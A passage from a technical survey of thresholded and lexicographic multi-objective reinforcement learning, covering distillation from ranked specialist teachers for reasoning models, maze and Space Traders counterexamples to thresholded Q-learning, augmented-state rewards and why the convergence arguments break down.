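where $J_i$ is the average score on objective $i$. They tested the models on three mathematics competitions, with 50 answers per problem. In the simpler experiment, one specialist covers both correctness and reasoning and another covers conciseness.

| Two specialists | Accuracy | Reasoning | Conciseness |
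|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Without projection | 95.3% | 97.3% | 43.5% |
| Teachers assigned at random | 30.4% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |

Weighted sums did much worse on the top objective. With equal weights, reinforcement learning cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. With 25 times as much weight on correctness, accuracy was 70.0%, still slightly below the starting 71.1%. Averaging the specialists' parameters, with extra weight on the reasoning specialist, kept 72.7% of the accuracy gain.

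The reasoning specialist alone is a harder comparison. The student matched it on accuracy and reasoning and was only slightly more concise. Projection was active for only 0.6% of answers. Under the routing rule, projection can apply to an answer only when the conciseness specialist teaches it, so that specialist taught very few answers. Most of the student's gain in conciseness probably came from imitating the reasoning specialist, whose answers were already shorter than the starting model's.

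The second experiment has five objectives and four specialists, and the one for correct reasoning also handles wrong answers.

| Four specialists | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| Without projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Teachers assigned at random | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
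| Correct-reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |

No other combined model kept more than 57.1% of the accuracy gain. But the specialist for correct reasoning has higher point estimates than the student on each of the first three objectives, so it would be the better model under a strict ranking. The student is ahead only on efficiency and conciseness.

Choosing teachers by rank clearly matters, since random assignment left the student less accurate than when it started. The evidence for projection is weaker. Removing it in the second experiment lowered retained accuracy by 36.6 points, or about 1.5 percentage points of actual accuracy. Three training runs of the two-specialist version that differed only in random seed retained between 89.4% and 120.2% of the accuracy gain. If the four-specialist version varies as much, 36.6 points is about 1.7 standard deviations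 of the difference between two runs. Neither ablation replaces a fixed mark with a moving one, so the effect of that choice has to be inferred from the rule itself.

### Problems the model never solves

For correctness, the moving mark and the fixed mark give different results only when all eight answers to a problem are wrong. The average is then 0, so no answer falls below it, and a moving mark would pass all eight while the fixed mark fails them. If some answers are correct and some are wrong, the average is between 0 and 1, so both marks pass the correct answers and fail the wrong ones. If all eight are correct, both marks pass them all.

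Jang and colleagues chose a fixed threshold for this reason. With a moving threshold, a wrong answer to an unsolved problem would be judged on the next objective, and the student might learn to shorten it. This is the same mistake as accepting A in the test case because the agent has not yet done better.

With a fixed threshold, the student's answers to a problem it never solves always go to the correctness teacher. If 16 of the 64 problems in a training step are beyond the student, at least 128 of its 512 answers go to that teacher, however long or inefficient they are. In the two-specialist experiment, the correctness teacher also covers reasoning, so only the conciseness teacher doesn't receive these answers. With four specialists, the verification and efficiency teachers don't receive them either.

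Jang and colleagues call this shortage routing starvation and expect it to worsen as the number of objectives grows. In their second experiment, the three lower-ranked specialists together taught only about 14% of the answers. Jang and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each specialist a minimum share, softening the priorities or adapting the pass marks. Any of these could send wrong answers to a lower-ranked teacher, which would weaken the protection the fixed mark provides.

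The score only selects the teacher, and the student imitates that teacher whether or not the teacher can solve the problem. The fixed mark therefore does not make the student maximise correctness in the way that thresholded Q-learning maximises its top objective. If the teacher can solve the problem, the student may begin to produce correct answers, which then move on to the lower-ranked objectives. Otherwise, the student stops improving once it resembles the teacher, and its answers to that problem remain wrong.

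## Applying one threshold in every state

A fixed threshold can lead the agent to choose poorly even when some policy meets it from the starting state, because thresholded Q-learning compares the threshold with the value of continuing from each state. That value rises as the agent nears a goal and falls as it uses up the available rewards, so the same threshold may be out of reach in one state and too easy to meet in another.

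### A goal behind a penalty tile

Both errors appear in the small maze from Tercan and Prabhu, where the agent can cross a penalty tile or take a detour around it. The goal is two squares above the start, with the penalty tile in between, so the detour is right, up, up, left. A move off the edge of the grid leaves the agent where it is. The top objective has a terminal-only reward, which is 1 when the agent enters the goal and 0 before then.

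With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the values of some moves on the top objective:

| Position | Move | Fewest moves to the goal, including this one | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up, onto the penalty tile | 2 | 0.9 |
| Start | Down, against the edge | 3 | 0.81 |
| Start | Right, to begin the detour | 4 | 0.729 |
| Square beside the goal | Left, into the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Square beside the goal | Right, against the edge | 2 | 0.9 |

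If the threshold is 1, only a move into the goal meets it. The agent ignores the second objective everywhere else and incurs the penalty.

Lowering the threshold to 0.729 makes the detour acceptable, along with every other move in the table. The second objective then rules out the penalty tile but leaves the other moves tied, since none of them incurs a penalty. The agent may keep moving against the bottom edge forever. If it does take the detour, it may stop beside the goal and keep moving against the right edge instead of entering. An agent that breaks ties at random would eventually reach the goal by chance.

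No other threshold solves the problem. The threshold must be at most $\gamma^3$ to permit the detour. Pressing against the edge is worth $\gamma^2$ at the start and $\gamma$ beside the goal, both at least $\gamma^3$, so any threshold that permits the detour also permits pressing against the edge in both places.

Without discounting, every move has a value of 1, because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards. Every move therefore meets a threshold of 1, and the agent may never reach the goal. Each value is correct if the agent heads for the goal from the next step on, but the agent then applies the same test and can put off the goal again.

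Comparing whole policies avoids this mistake. A policy that stays at the start forever has a top return of 0, so under the clipped order it fails any positive threshold. With a threshold of 0.729, the clipped order selects the detour.

Earlier experiments on deep-sea treasure, also without discounting, did not reveal the problem. Tercan and Prabhu suggest this is because that task's second objective rewards short trips, which encourages the submarine to finish. In the maze, only the top objective encourages the agent to finish, and it has no influence once every move meets its threshold.

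### Slack in the same maze

A slack measured from the best value in each state seems better suited to the maze, because the cut-off rises as the agent approaches the goal. Let the slack be $\delta$ and the goal reward $R$. Beside the goal, the agent should go in, which is worth $R$, and should not press against the edge, which is worth $\gamma R$. The slack must therefore be too small to cover the difference:

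$$\delta < R(1-\gamma).$$

At the start, the agent should be free to begin the detour, worth $\gamma^3 R$, although going straight up is worth $\gamma R$. That requires

$$\delta \ge R\gamma(1-\gamma^2).$$

Both conditions can hold only if $\gamma(1-\gamma^2) < 1-\gamma$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $\gamma(1+\gamma) < 1$, or

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma - 1 < 0,$$

which is true for discount factors below $(\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.62$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the slack would have to be below 0.1 and at least 0.171. Tercan and Prabhu point out that researchers treat the discount factor as a property of the task and usually set it close to 1. At 0.62, a reward ten moves away would count for about 1% of its face value.

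A discount factor below 0.62 is necessary but not sufficient, because it only prevents the agent from stopping beside the goal. At the start, pressing against the edge gives up $R\gamma(1-\gamma)$, which is always less than the $R\gamma(1-\gamma^2)$ given up by taking the detour. Any slack that allows the detour therefore also allows the agent to stay at the start.

Penalizing each move doesn't help either. Suppose the top objective gives $-1$ for every move except the one into the goal. Without discounting, the detour lowers the return by 2 compared with the direct route, while a wasted move beside the goal lowers it by 1. To allow the detour but not the wasted move, the slack would have to be at least 2 and less than 1, which is impossible. With discounting, the detour lowers the return by $\gamma + \gamma^2$ and the wasted move still lowers it by 1, so $\gamma$ must again be below about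 0.62.

A relative slack $\eta$ accepts any action worth at least $1-\eta$ times the best value in the state. The proportional tolerance that Skalse and colleagues used in their experiments has this form. A delay of $k$ moves multiplies the value by $\gamma^k$, so the agent accepts it if

$$\gamma^k \ge 1-\eta.$$

The detour delays the agent by two moves, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it requires a slack of at least 19%. That slack also lets the agent waste one or two moves in any state. Because the agent measures each delay from the best value in its current state, earlier delays do not count. It can therefore waste a move at every step and never reach the goal, without exceeding the slack.

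### Wanting a detour early and late, but not in between

A second maze shows that a single threshold can be wrong even if the agent always reaches the goal. Four rows of penalty tiles lie between the start and the goal, which are ten moves apart. Crossing the first or last row incurs a penalty of 5, and crossing either middle row incurs a penalty of 4. Tercan and Prabhu count two extra moves for each row avoided. A natural compromise is to go around the two rows with the higher penalty and straight through the other two.

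The table gives the value of each choice on the top objective, assuming a goal reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and the shortest route after that choice.

| Row | Penalty | Straight through | Around | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.387 | 0.314 | 0.074 |
| Second | 4 | 0.478 | 0.387 | 0.091 |
| Third | 4 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.171 |

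The agent needs a threshold of at most 0.314 to go around the first row, but one above 0.387 to rule out a detour around the second and go straight through. More generally, values rise on the way to the goal, so a fixed threshold that permits a detour early in the episode also permits every later one.

An absolute slack has the opposite bias. A slack large enough to permit the last detour, at least 0.171, also permits the other three. A relative slack treats every row the same, since every detour reduces the value by 19%.

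A single threshold can still express the compromise if it applies to the whole episode. Suppose the designer allows four extra moves, for a total of fourteen. The threshold from the start is then $0.9^{13} \approx 0.254$. If each detour adds two moves, the agent can take two detours, and it reduces the total penalty most by avoiding the rows with a penalty of 5. The clipped order therefore selects the desired policy. Thresholded Q-learning with the same threshold accepts every detour in the table, because each has a value above 0.254. If the agent goes around all four rows, it needs eighteen moves and its return is $0.9^{17} \approx 0.167$, so it misses an attainable threshold even though it passed the test at every step.

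Tercan and Prabhu state as a proposition that thresholded Q-learning does not work when the top objective has a terminal-only reward and pushes the agent to finish, while the second objective does not. They support this with the first maze, which shows that the method can fail on such tasks, but it does not fail on all of them. If the penalty tile were off the shortest route, an agent with a threshold of 1 would take that route and satisfy both objectives. The evidence that the method works on some tasks also consists of individual cases, such as deep-sea treasure and Li and Czarnecki's driving agent, and Tercan and Prabhu note that the original papers claim no more than that. They also tried several changes to the update rule on these mazes, and a policy-gradient method that needs no test in each state.

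### Rewards the agent already has

Before these mazes, Tercan and Prabhu knew of only one published failure of thresholded Q-learning, which Vamplew and four co-authors reported in 2011. It occurs when the top objective gives rewards before the end of the episode, because the threshold test leaves out rewards already received.

Suppose a delivery robot has a threshold of 10 parcels and has delivered 8. It can finish with a quiet route that adds 2 parcels and scores 9 on the second objective, or a busy route that adds 6 and scores 1. The quiet route brings the total to 10, so the robot should take it. But the test compares 2 and 6 with 10. Both fall short, so the robot maximises the top objective, takes the busy route and finishes with 14 parcels, four more than it needed.

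When the threshold is an upper limit, the test is instead too lenient. Suppose the robot may use at most 10 units of energy and has already used 8. A route that needs another 6 units passes the test, because 6 is less than 10, but it brings the total to 14 and breaks a limit that the robot might have kept. According to Tercan and Prabhu, in the 2011 experiments a weighted sum did better than thresholded Q-learning on tasks with rewards before the final step, but worse on tasks where most of the good compromises cannot be selected by any weighted sum.

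In a task without randomness, the correct test is easy to write down. After $t$ steps, an action is good enough if the rewards so far and the discounted value of continuing add up to the threshold:

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t Q_1(s_t, a) \ge \tau_1.$$

The ordinary test omits both the sum and the factor $\gamma^t$. The sum matters in the robot example. In the mazes, only the factor matters, because the agent receives no reward before the goal. With the factor included and a threshold of 0.729, an agent in the first maze that arrives beside the goal after three moves needs a value of at least $0.729/0.9^3 = 1$, so it has to enter the goal.

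To use this test, the agent must know its total so far and the number of steps it has taken. These quantities have to become part of the state, because the right action in a given square may depend on them. When outcomes are random and the threshold applies to the average, adding them to the state may still not be enough.

### Space Traders

Vamplew and colleagues designed *Space Traders*, the cargo trip with three routes on each leg, to show this. The highest-priority objective gives a reward of 1 for a successful return and 0 before that.

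| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if successful | Time if not | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Safe | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | Safe | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is a success probability of 0.88. Of the nine policies that always take the same route on each leg, the four that take a risk on both legs succeed at most 81% of the time. These are the other five:

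| Way out | Way back | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 22 |
| Safe | Direct | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| Direct | Safe | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Safe | Teleporter | 0.85 | 12 |
| Teleporter | Safe | 0.85 | 8.5 |

Three policies meet the threshold, and the fastest of them goes out directly and returns by the safe route.

An agent that applies the threshold separately in each state does not find it. At the far planet, the teleporter's success probability of 0.85 is below the threshold, while the direct route's 0.9 and the safe route's 1 are above it. The agent will therefore return by the direct route, which is faster than the safe one. At the start, it assumes this direct return, so the round trip has a success probability of 0.9 if it goes out by the safe route, 0.81 by the direct route and 0.765 by the teleporter. Only the safe route out meets the threshold, so the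 agent goes out safely and returns directly.

That policy succeeds exactly as often as the best one but takes 5.4 units longer. It meets the threshold, so the designer could not tell from the agent's success rate that anything was wrong. The threshold allows one risky flight, and the agent takes the risk on the way back, where it saves 2.1 units on average. The same risk on the way out would save 7.5 units, partly because a ship that fails there never makes the 10-unit return flight.

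Adding the rewards so far does not change the choice, because a ship at the far planet has earned nothing yet, whichever route it took. The agent would need to account for the trips that never reached the planet. After a direct flight out, one ship in ten is already lost, so the return would need a success probability of at least $0.88/0.9 \approx 0.978$. After a safe flight out, 0.88 is enough.

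Vamplew and colleagues trace the difficulty to earlier work on planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, and reproduce an example in which chance decides which of two situations the agent faces. In the first, which occurs 20% of the time, the agent can succeed for certain at a cost of 50 or half the time at a cost of 10. In the second, it can succeed 75% of the time at a cost of 30, or give up at no cost. The required probability of success is 0.6. The lower-cost plan in the first situation fails this threshold when tested separately, because it succeeds only half the time. But if the agent combines it with the 75% plan in the second situation, it succeeds $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 70\%$ of the time overall, and its average cost is 8 lower than if it had chosen the certain plan. Whether the lower-cost plan is acceptable in the first situation therefore depends on what the agent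 does in the second, even though the two situations never occur in the same episode.

Judging each episode separately would remove the conflict, but it would also change the goal. A single trip either succeeds or fails, so to meet the 88% threshold the agent would have to succeed every time and take the safe route both ways, for an average time of 22. Randomising between whole policies improves on all nine deterministic policies. If the ship teleports out and returns safely on a random 65% of trips, and takes the safe route both ways on the rest, it succeeds 90.25% of the time in an average of 13.225 units. Raising that share to 80% lowers the success rate to exactly 88% and the average time to 11.2. Vamplew and colleagues note that many applications need more consistent behaviour than this, so a method that finds the best deterministic policy would still be useful.

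### Four ways to train the trader

Ding and colleagues tested how often different learners find the best deterministic policy, training each one 20 times for 20,000 episodes. The baseline learner already adds its estimate of the average reward collected so far to the value of continuing. With a constant learning rate, it ended with the best policy in 1 run, the safe-out, direct-back policy in 13, the safe route both ways in 4, and a policy that misses the threshold in 2.

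Some of that variety came from noise in the learner's estimates. When the learning rate shrank steadily to zero, the estimates became more accurate, and all 20 runs ended with the safe-out, direct-back policy. This is the wrong policy, and the one that the analysis of the two legs predicts.

Their first fix was to change the rewards so that a failed trip earned $-1$ on the top objective instead of 0. The equivalent threshold is $0.88 \times 1 + 0.12 \times (-1) = 0.76$. A ship that has flown out directly now arrives with an expected total of $-0.1$. Returning directly adds 0.8 on average, which brings the total to 0.7, below the threshold, while returning safely brings it to 0.9. With a shrinking learning rate, all 20 runs found the best policy.

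The success depended on when the penalty came. Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state to the direct flight out, so that a failure ended the episode one step later. The penalty then no longer counted toward the average reward for choosing that flight. A ship at the far planet again had an expected total of zero, and none of the 20 runs found the best policy.

The second repair gave the learner statistics about other episodes. The algorithm, called MOSS, estimates the probability $p(s)$ of reaching a state, the average reward $P(s)$ collected by then, and the average return $E_{\neg s}$ of episodes that never reach it. It then scores each action by

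$$U(a) = p(s)\bigl(P(s) + Q(s,a)\bigr) + \bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)E_{\neg s}.$$

After a direct flight out, the success probability of a direct return is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81$, so the learner correctly rejects it. MOSS found the best policy in all 20 runs.

When Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, making safe out and direct back the best policy, MOSS still chose direct out and safe back every time. Its estimate of the chance of reaching the far planet includes exploratory trips, some of which fail on the way out. The direct return meets the threshold only if that estimate is at least 0.978. The safe route alone reaches this level, but a mixture with riskier flights does not. A version that gathered its statistics in a separate phase, without exploration, also failed to solve the problem.

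The last method removes the decision at the far planet. The learner commits to one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and learns the average return of each policy. The method worked in nearly every run on all three versions of the task.

| Method | Original, shrinking rate | Original, constant rate | Travel times exchanged | Failure delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | – | – |
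| Changed rewards | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | – | 0 of 20 |
| MOSS | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Complete policies | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The last two columns are for a shrinking learning rate, and a dash marks a combination without a reported result.

Choosing among complete policies helps diagnose the problem but is impractical as a remedy, because there are too many policies to compare. With three actions, two states give 9 policies, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues also describe K-learning, which Vincent published in 2024. It usually finds the best policy by making its values depend on the agent's whole path, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

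The column for a constant learning rate shows a second problem, which remains even when the agent makes no decisions along the way. Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, at which an estimated success probability of 0.9 keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.02, as large as its distance from the threshold. In one run they examined, the policy of flying directly both ways, which succeeds 81% of the time, happened to succeed on several trips in a row and briefly appeared to meet the threshold.

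All of these results come from one tiny task and its variants. They show that the baseline, the changed rewards and MOSS are not general solutions, but not how often such failures occur elsewhere. Ding and colleagues suspect that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard test tasks contain little randomness.

### Carrying the total in the state

Adding the total to the state does work when the requirement applies to each episode. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this with a driver whose company refunds tolls up to a budget. The driver wants the most enjoyable destination within the budget and has no reason to spend less. Each state becomes a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the current city and $c$ is the money left, which may be negative. A road with a toll of $h$ leads from $(s, c)$ to $(s', c-h)$.

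The two objectives then reduce to a single reward, paid on arrival:

$$\hat R = \begin{cases} p(s') & \text{if } c' \ge 0,\\ \lambda c' & \text{if } c' < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $p(s')$ is the pleasure of the destination, which must be positive, $c'$ is the money left on arrival and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Every trip within the budget has a positive score, and every trip over the budget has a negative one. Ordinary Q-learning can maximise this reward, with its usual guarantee of convergence if the set of states is finite.

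For a budget of 50 and $\lambda = 1$, three trips might score as follows.

| Destination | Tolls | Pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Mountains | 55 | 9 | −5 |
| Capital | 70 | 10 | −20 |

The driver goes to the coast. If the coast road closes, the budget is unattainable, and the reward ranks the remaining trips by how far they exceed it. The driver then goes to the mountains, as under the clipped order. The two rankings differ only if trips exceed the budget by the same amount, in which case the clipped order ranks the more enjoyable one higher, while this reward ranks them equally.

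Tercan and Prabhu warn that a learner may avoid every destination until it learns to stay within the budget, because arriving earns a negative reward and driving on earns nothing. If no trip fits the budget, avoiding every destination remains the better choice even after learning, since driving forever scores 0 and the mountains score $-5$. The designer therefore has to set a deadline and make the penalty for missing it worse than the reward for any arrival.

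The choice of $\lambda$ can also change the ranking when tolls vary, although any positive value gives the same ranking when they are fixed. Suppose the tolls to the mountains are 45 on nine trips out of ten and 65 on the tenth. The average is 47, so the mountains are acceptable under the clipped order, which averages first, and they rank above the coast for their pleasure of 9. Under the single reward, the mountains get $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 15\lambda$. This is 6.6 with $\lambda = 1$, so the driver goes to the mountains, but 5.1 with $\lambda = 2$, so the driver goes to the coast. The constant now determines how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of overspending, a trade-off the ranking was supposed to avoid.

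Something similar happens if the driver also enjoys places along the way. Tercan and Prabhu offer two solutions. One is to add the accumulated pleasure to the state and reward it on arrival only if the driver has kept to the budget. This preserves the ranking but enlarges the state again. The other is to reward pleasure as it occurs and subtract a large constant from the final reward of any trip over the budget. Trips within the budget then still rank above the others. But if every trip exceeds the budget, the pleasure still counts toward each total. With $\lambda = 1$, a trip that is 5 over the budget and earns 9 along the way ranks above one that is 4 over and earns 3, so the second objective determines the order of two trips that differ on the first. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 restores the intended order in this example, but how large $\lambda$ must be depends on the task.

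### Time, score and the size of the problem

*Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) defines a thresholded-reward decision process in which each state includes the number of steps remaining before the deadline and the total so far. The agent receives a single reward at the end, which depends on whether it has won, drawn or lost. Because each step leads to a state with one fewer step remaining, an algorithm can work backwards from the final states, calculating each value once.

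The robot-soccer model also has a defensive style of play. A team that always plays the balanced style wins 44.2% of its 120-step games and loses as many. The best policy attacks when the team is behind and defends when it is ahead, and switches at smaller score differences as time runs out. It wins about 50% of games and loses 35%.

McMillen and Veloso's final reward is $-1$ for any defeat, regardless of the margin. A team that is three goals behind with two steps left can no longer draw, so every action has the same value and their program plays in the balanced way by default. The driver's reward would still be higher for a smaller deficit. Adding the total to the state does not determine whether a near miss is better than a bad one, so a designer who uses an augmented state also has to decide how to score failures.

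The amount of computation is a much larger problem. If the original task has $|S|$ states, an episode lasts $h$ steps and each reward is a whole number between $-m$ and $m$, the number of states in the expanded task grows in proportion to $|S|h^2m$, and the running time in proportion to $|A||S|^2h^2m$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The soccer model has only three states, but over 120 steps it can expand to up to 43,923 states. Doubling the length of the game roughly quadruples that number. McMillen and Veloso therefore also studied approximations, such as letting the team change its play only every few steps, or ignoring the threshold until the end of the game is near.

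Each additional threshold needs its own running total. With 50 cities and 201 possible amounts of money left, the driver's problem has 10,050 states. A second budget with 201 levels raises that to about 2 million. Tercan and Prabhu's reward for several thresholds penalises the agent for the threshold it misses by the most, regardless of that threshold's rank. To respect the ranking, they still have to search for thresholds that the agent can meet together.

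An ordinary agent needs rewards only during training and can then act on the state alone. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent with a running total of rewards in its state must keep receiving them in use, since otherwise it cannot determine its current state. A driver can easily keep track of tolls, but the total is harder to supply if the rewards came from a simulator or from people who scored the agent's behaviour during training.

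## Why the value updates can mislead or oscillate

When a requirement applies to each episode, adding the running total to the state lets ordinary Q-learning solve the task with its usual convergence guarantee. Thresholded Q-learning normally omits this total and has no such guarantee. Its value estimates may never converge, or may converge to the wrong values. Even when it learns the correct values, it can choose bad actions because its rule for turning values into actions is flawed. Fixing one of these problems can cause another.

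### Why ordinary Q-learning settles

Two hypothetical agents learn the same task from different tables of guesses, and matching guesses in the two tables differ by at most 10. Both agents replace every guess with the reward plus the discounted highest guess in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The rewards are the same for both agents, and their highest guesses in any next state differ by at most 10 because all matching guesses do. Discounting shrinks this gap, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the new tables differ by at most 9. After 20 rounds they differ by at most about 1.2, and after 100 rounds by less than 0.001.

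If $T$ stands for one round of updates and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the largest difference between two tables, then

$$\lVert TQ - TQ' \rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert Q - Q' \rVert.$$

Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, which Tercan cites for this purpose, exactly one table stays the same under the update, and every starting table approaches it. That table is $Q^*$, and the condition that it stays the same is the Bellman equation:

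$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr).$$

A learning agent observes only one random next state at a time, so its updates are noisy. The shrinking learning rate averages out the noise.

### Where the argument breaks

Tercan and Prabhu say the guarantee is missing because the Bellman equation does not hold for the thresholded order. Clipping alone does not stop the updates from converging, because clipping two numbers at the same level never increases the difference between them. For example, 12 and 9 differ by 3, but clipped at 10 they differ by 1. The clipped update for the top objective is therefore still a contraction and converges to a single table of values, but those values can be wrong.

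The contraction fails at the lower-ranked objectives because the actions included in their lookahead depend on estimates for the objectives above them. Suppose a state leads to the test case, in which B earns 0.80 on the top objective and 2 on the second, C earns 0.79 and 9, and the threshold is 0.79. If the agent estimates C's top value at 0.789, only B passes the threshold, and the lookahead value for the second objective is 2. If the estimate is 0.791, C passes too, and the value is 9. A difference of 0.002 between two value tables therefore produces a difference of 7, as would a difference of a millionth if the two estimates were on opposite sides of the threshold.

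Gábor and colleagues knew of this obstacle in 1998. They point out that under any norm, meaning any consistent way of measuring the distance between lists of values, the lexicographic maximum can move lists farther apart, so they had to argue for convergence in another way.

### The 1998 recursion is a lower bound

The 1998 method stores values that are already clipped. For a fixed policy with non-negative rewards on the top objective, its table settles on the solution of

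$$\tilde v(s) = \min\Bigl(\tau_1,\ r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,\tilde v(s')\Bigr),$$

where $r(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ and $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The figure the designer wants is $\min(\tau_1, V_1(s))$, which clips the full return once, after averaging. The recursion clips the value of every later state as well. Clipping can only lower a number, so

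$$\tilde v(s) \le \min(\tau_1, V_1(s)).$$

If the stored value equals the threshold, the policy really does reach it. A stored value below the threshold proves nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and there is no discounting. One action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, so its true average value is 1, which meets the threshold. But the table clips the 2 to 1, so the action's stored value is 0.5. If the only other action always earns 0.6, neither action appears to reach the threshold, and the agent chooses the 0.6. It misses a threshold it could have met, and more training does not help because the stored value converges to 0.5.

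The error can be as large as the threshold. If the good state is worth 100 and comes up once in a hundred times, the true average is still 1 but the stored value is 0.01. In these examples, the stored value is the average of the clipped episode returns, but the clipped order does not clip returns before averaging them.

Discounting lowers the stored values further, even where nothing is random. No stored value exceeds $\tau_1$, so the continuation can contribute at most $\gamma\tau_1$ to an action's value. An action can therefore reach the threshold only if its own expected reward satisfies

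$$r \ge (1-\gamma)\,\tau_1.$$

For the hungry ass, with a threshold of 20 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 0.2 plates of food, exactly the amount it needs per step on average. The recursion requires that amount on every step. Eating earns 1 and can meet the requirement, but walking and standing guard earn nothing, so their stored values never exceed 19.8, however well the ass eats later. When it stands between the plates, the threshold always looks unattainable, and the ass heads wherever it expects the most food.

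In a 2004 revision of their paper, Gábor and colleagues present the recursion as an approximation, show that it gives a lower bound, and warn that it may lose the optimal solutions to the original problem. A note in the revision thanks Peter Geibel for pointing out a problem with how the original version turned the constrained task into an unconstrained one. The paper's tic-tac-toe experiments could not have exposed the error because they used no threshold, and Tercan observes that the paper never runs thresholded Q-learning.

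### A second bias, from sampling

Li and Czarnecki found another error, which appears only when the agent learns from experience. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 or 2, each half the time, and the threshold is again 1. The recursion averages the reward to 1 before clipping, so it gives the correct value. A learner instead clips each sample before averaging, so its targets are 0 and 1 and its estimate settles at 0.5.

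Storing full values removes both errors, because the update for the top objective is then ordinary Q-learning and converges to $Q_1^*$. The gamble gets its true value of 1 and meets the threshold, though noise can still affect the result, as it can for any value exactly at the threshold.

### What the convergence argument covers

Gábor and colleagues could not use a contraction for all objectives at once, so they took the objectives in order of rank, as Skalse and colleagues later did in their proof. They argue that, with exact updates, the values for each objective converge once the sets of actions left by higher-ranked objectives stop changing. They also prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the recursion under further conditions, including a fixed order that can compare any two lists and separate accumulation of each objective's rewards.

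The theorem guarantees only a policy that is optimal for the recursion. The ass's problem satisfies the theorem's conditions, but its recursion uses clipped values, so the guaranteed policy is best by the wrong measure. For Q-learning from samples, the paper says only that the same step-by-step analysis will generally give convergence.

The agent can eliminate an acceptable action just because it has updated that action fewer times than another. Suppose two actions are both worth more than a threshold of 10, and their clipped table entries start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and targets of 10, an entry rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, reaching 10 only when the computer rounds it up. If the agent has updated the first action three times and the second twice, their entries are 8.75 and 7.5. The elimination rule requires an exact tie, so it drops the second action. Skalse and colleagues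 describe the 1998 algorithm as a version of theirs with a tolerance of zero, a case that their convergence theorem for small tolerances excludes.

Gábor and colleagues also describe a method in which an early mistake is permanent. Heger's Q-hat learning, designed for worst-case problems, starts with estimates that are too high and only lowers them. Suppose the correct estimate on the second objective is 9, but early errors on the top objective leave only an action worth 2 available. The estimate falls to 2 and cannot rise when the better action becomes available again. Ordinary Q-learning would recover, because its updates can raise estimates as well as lower them.

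A planner that knows the transition probabilities can avoid the moving sets by finishing one objective before it starts the next. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* does this and counts down the steps remaining, so each value depends only on values that are already final. Its top objective is the largest single cost so far, which has to be part of the state even while the planner works on an objective that sums costs. The claims for learners are narrow. Alcaraz states that Neufeld's agent converges with strict lexicographic selection, leaving the discount factor aside, but makes no such claim for the thresholded version.

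### Correct values, wrong choice

A robot stands at a customer's door with a parcel. Delivering it gives a reward of 1 on the top objective and ends the episode, but disturbs the customer, which gives a reward of −1 on the second objective. Waiting gives a reward of 0 on both objectives and leaves the robot at the door. The discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7.

With full values, delivering is worth 1, and waiting is worth 0.9 if the robot delivers on the next step. Both values are correct and exceed the threshold of 0.7. Waiting is better for the second objective, so the robot puts off the delivery forever, just as the agent in the maze can put off entering the goal. Its return is 0, although delivering at once would have earned 1. If the reward were 1,000 and the threshold 700, its return would be 700 below the threshold.

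The robot's estimates are already correct, so improving them would not help. Li and Czarnecki warn of such failures, noting that policies that pass the test can be arbitrarily bad even if some policy exceeds the threshold from every state. They consider the method suitable only for tasks that tolerate small local imperfections.

The 1998 method would get this case right because it stores too low a value for waiting. It stores 0.7 for delivering and $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ for waiting, so only delivering passes. The same error would also rule out a worthwhile detour like the one in the maze.

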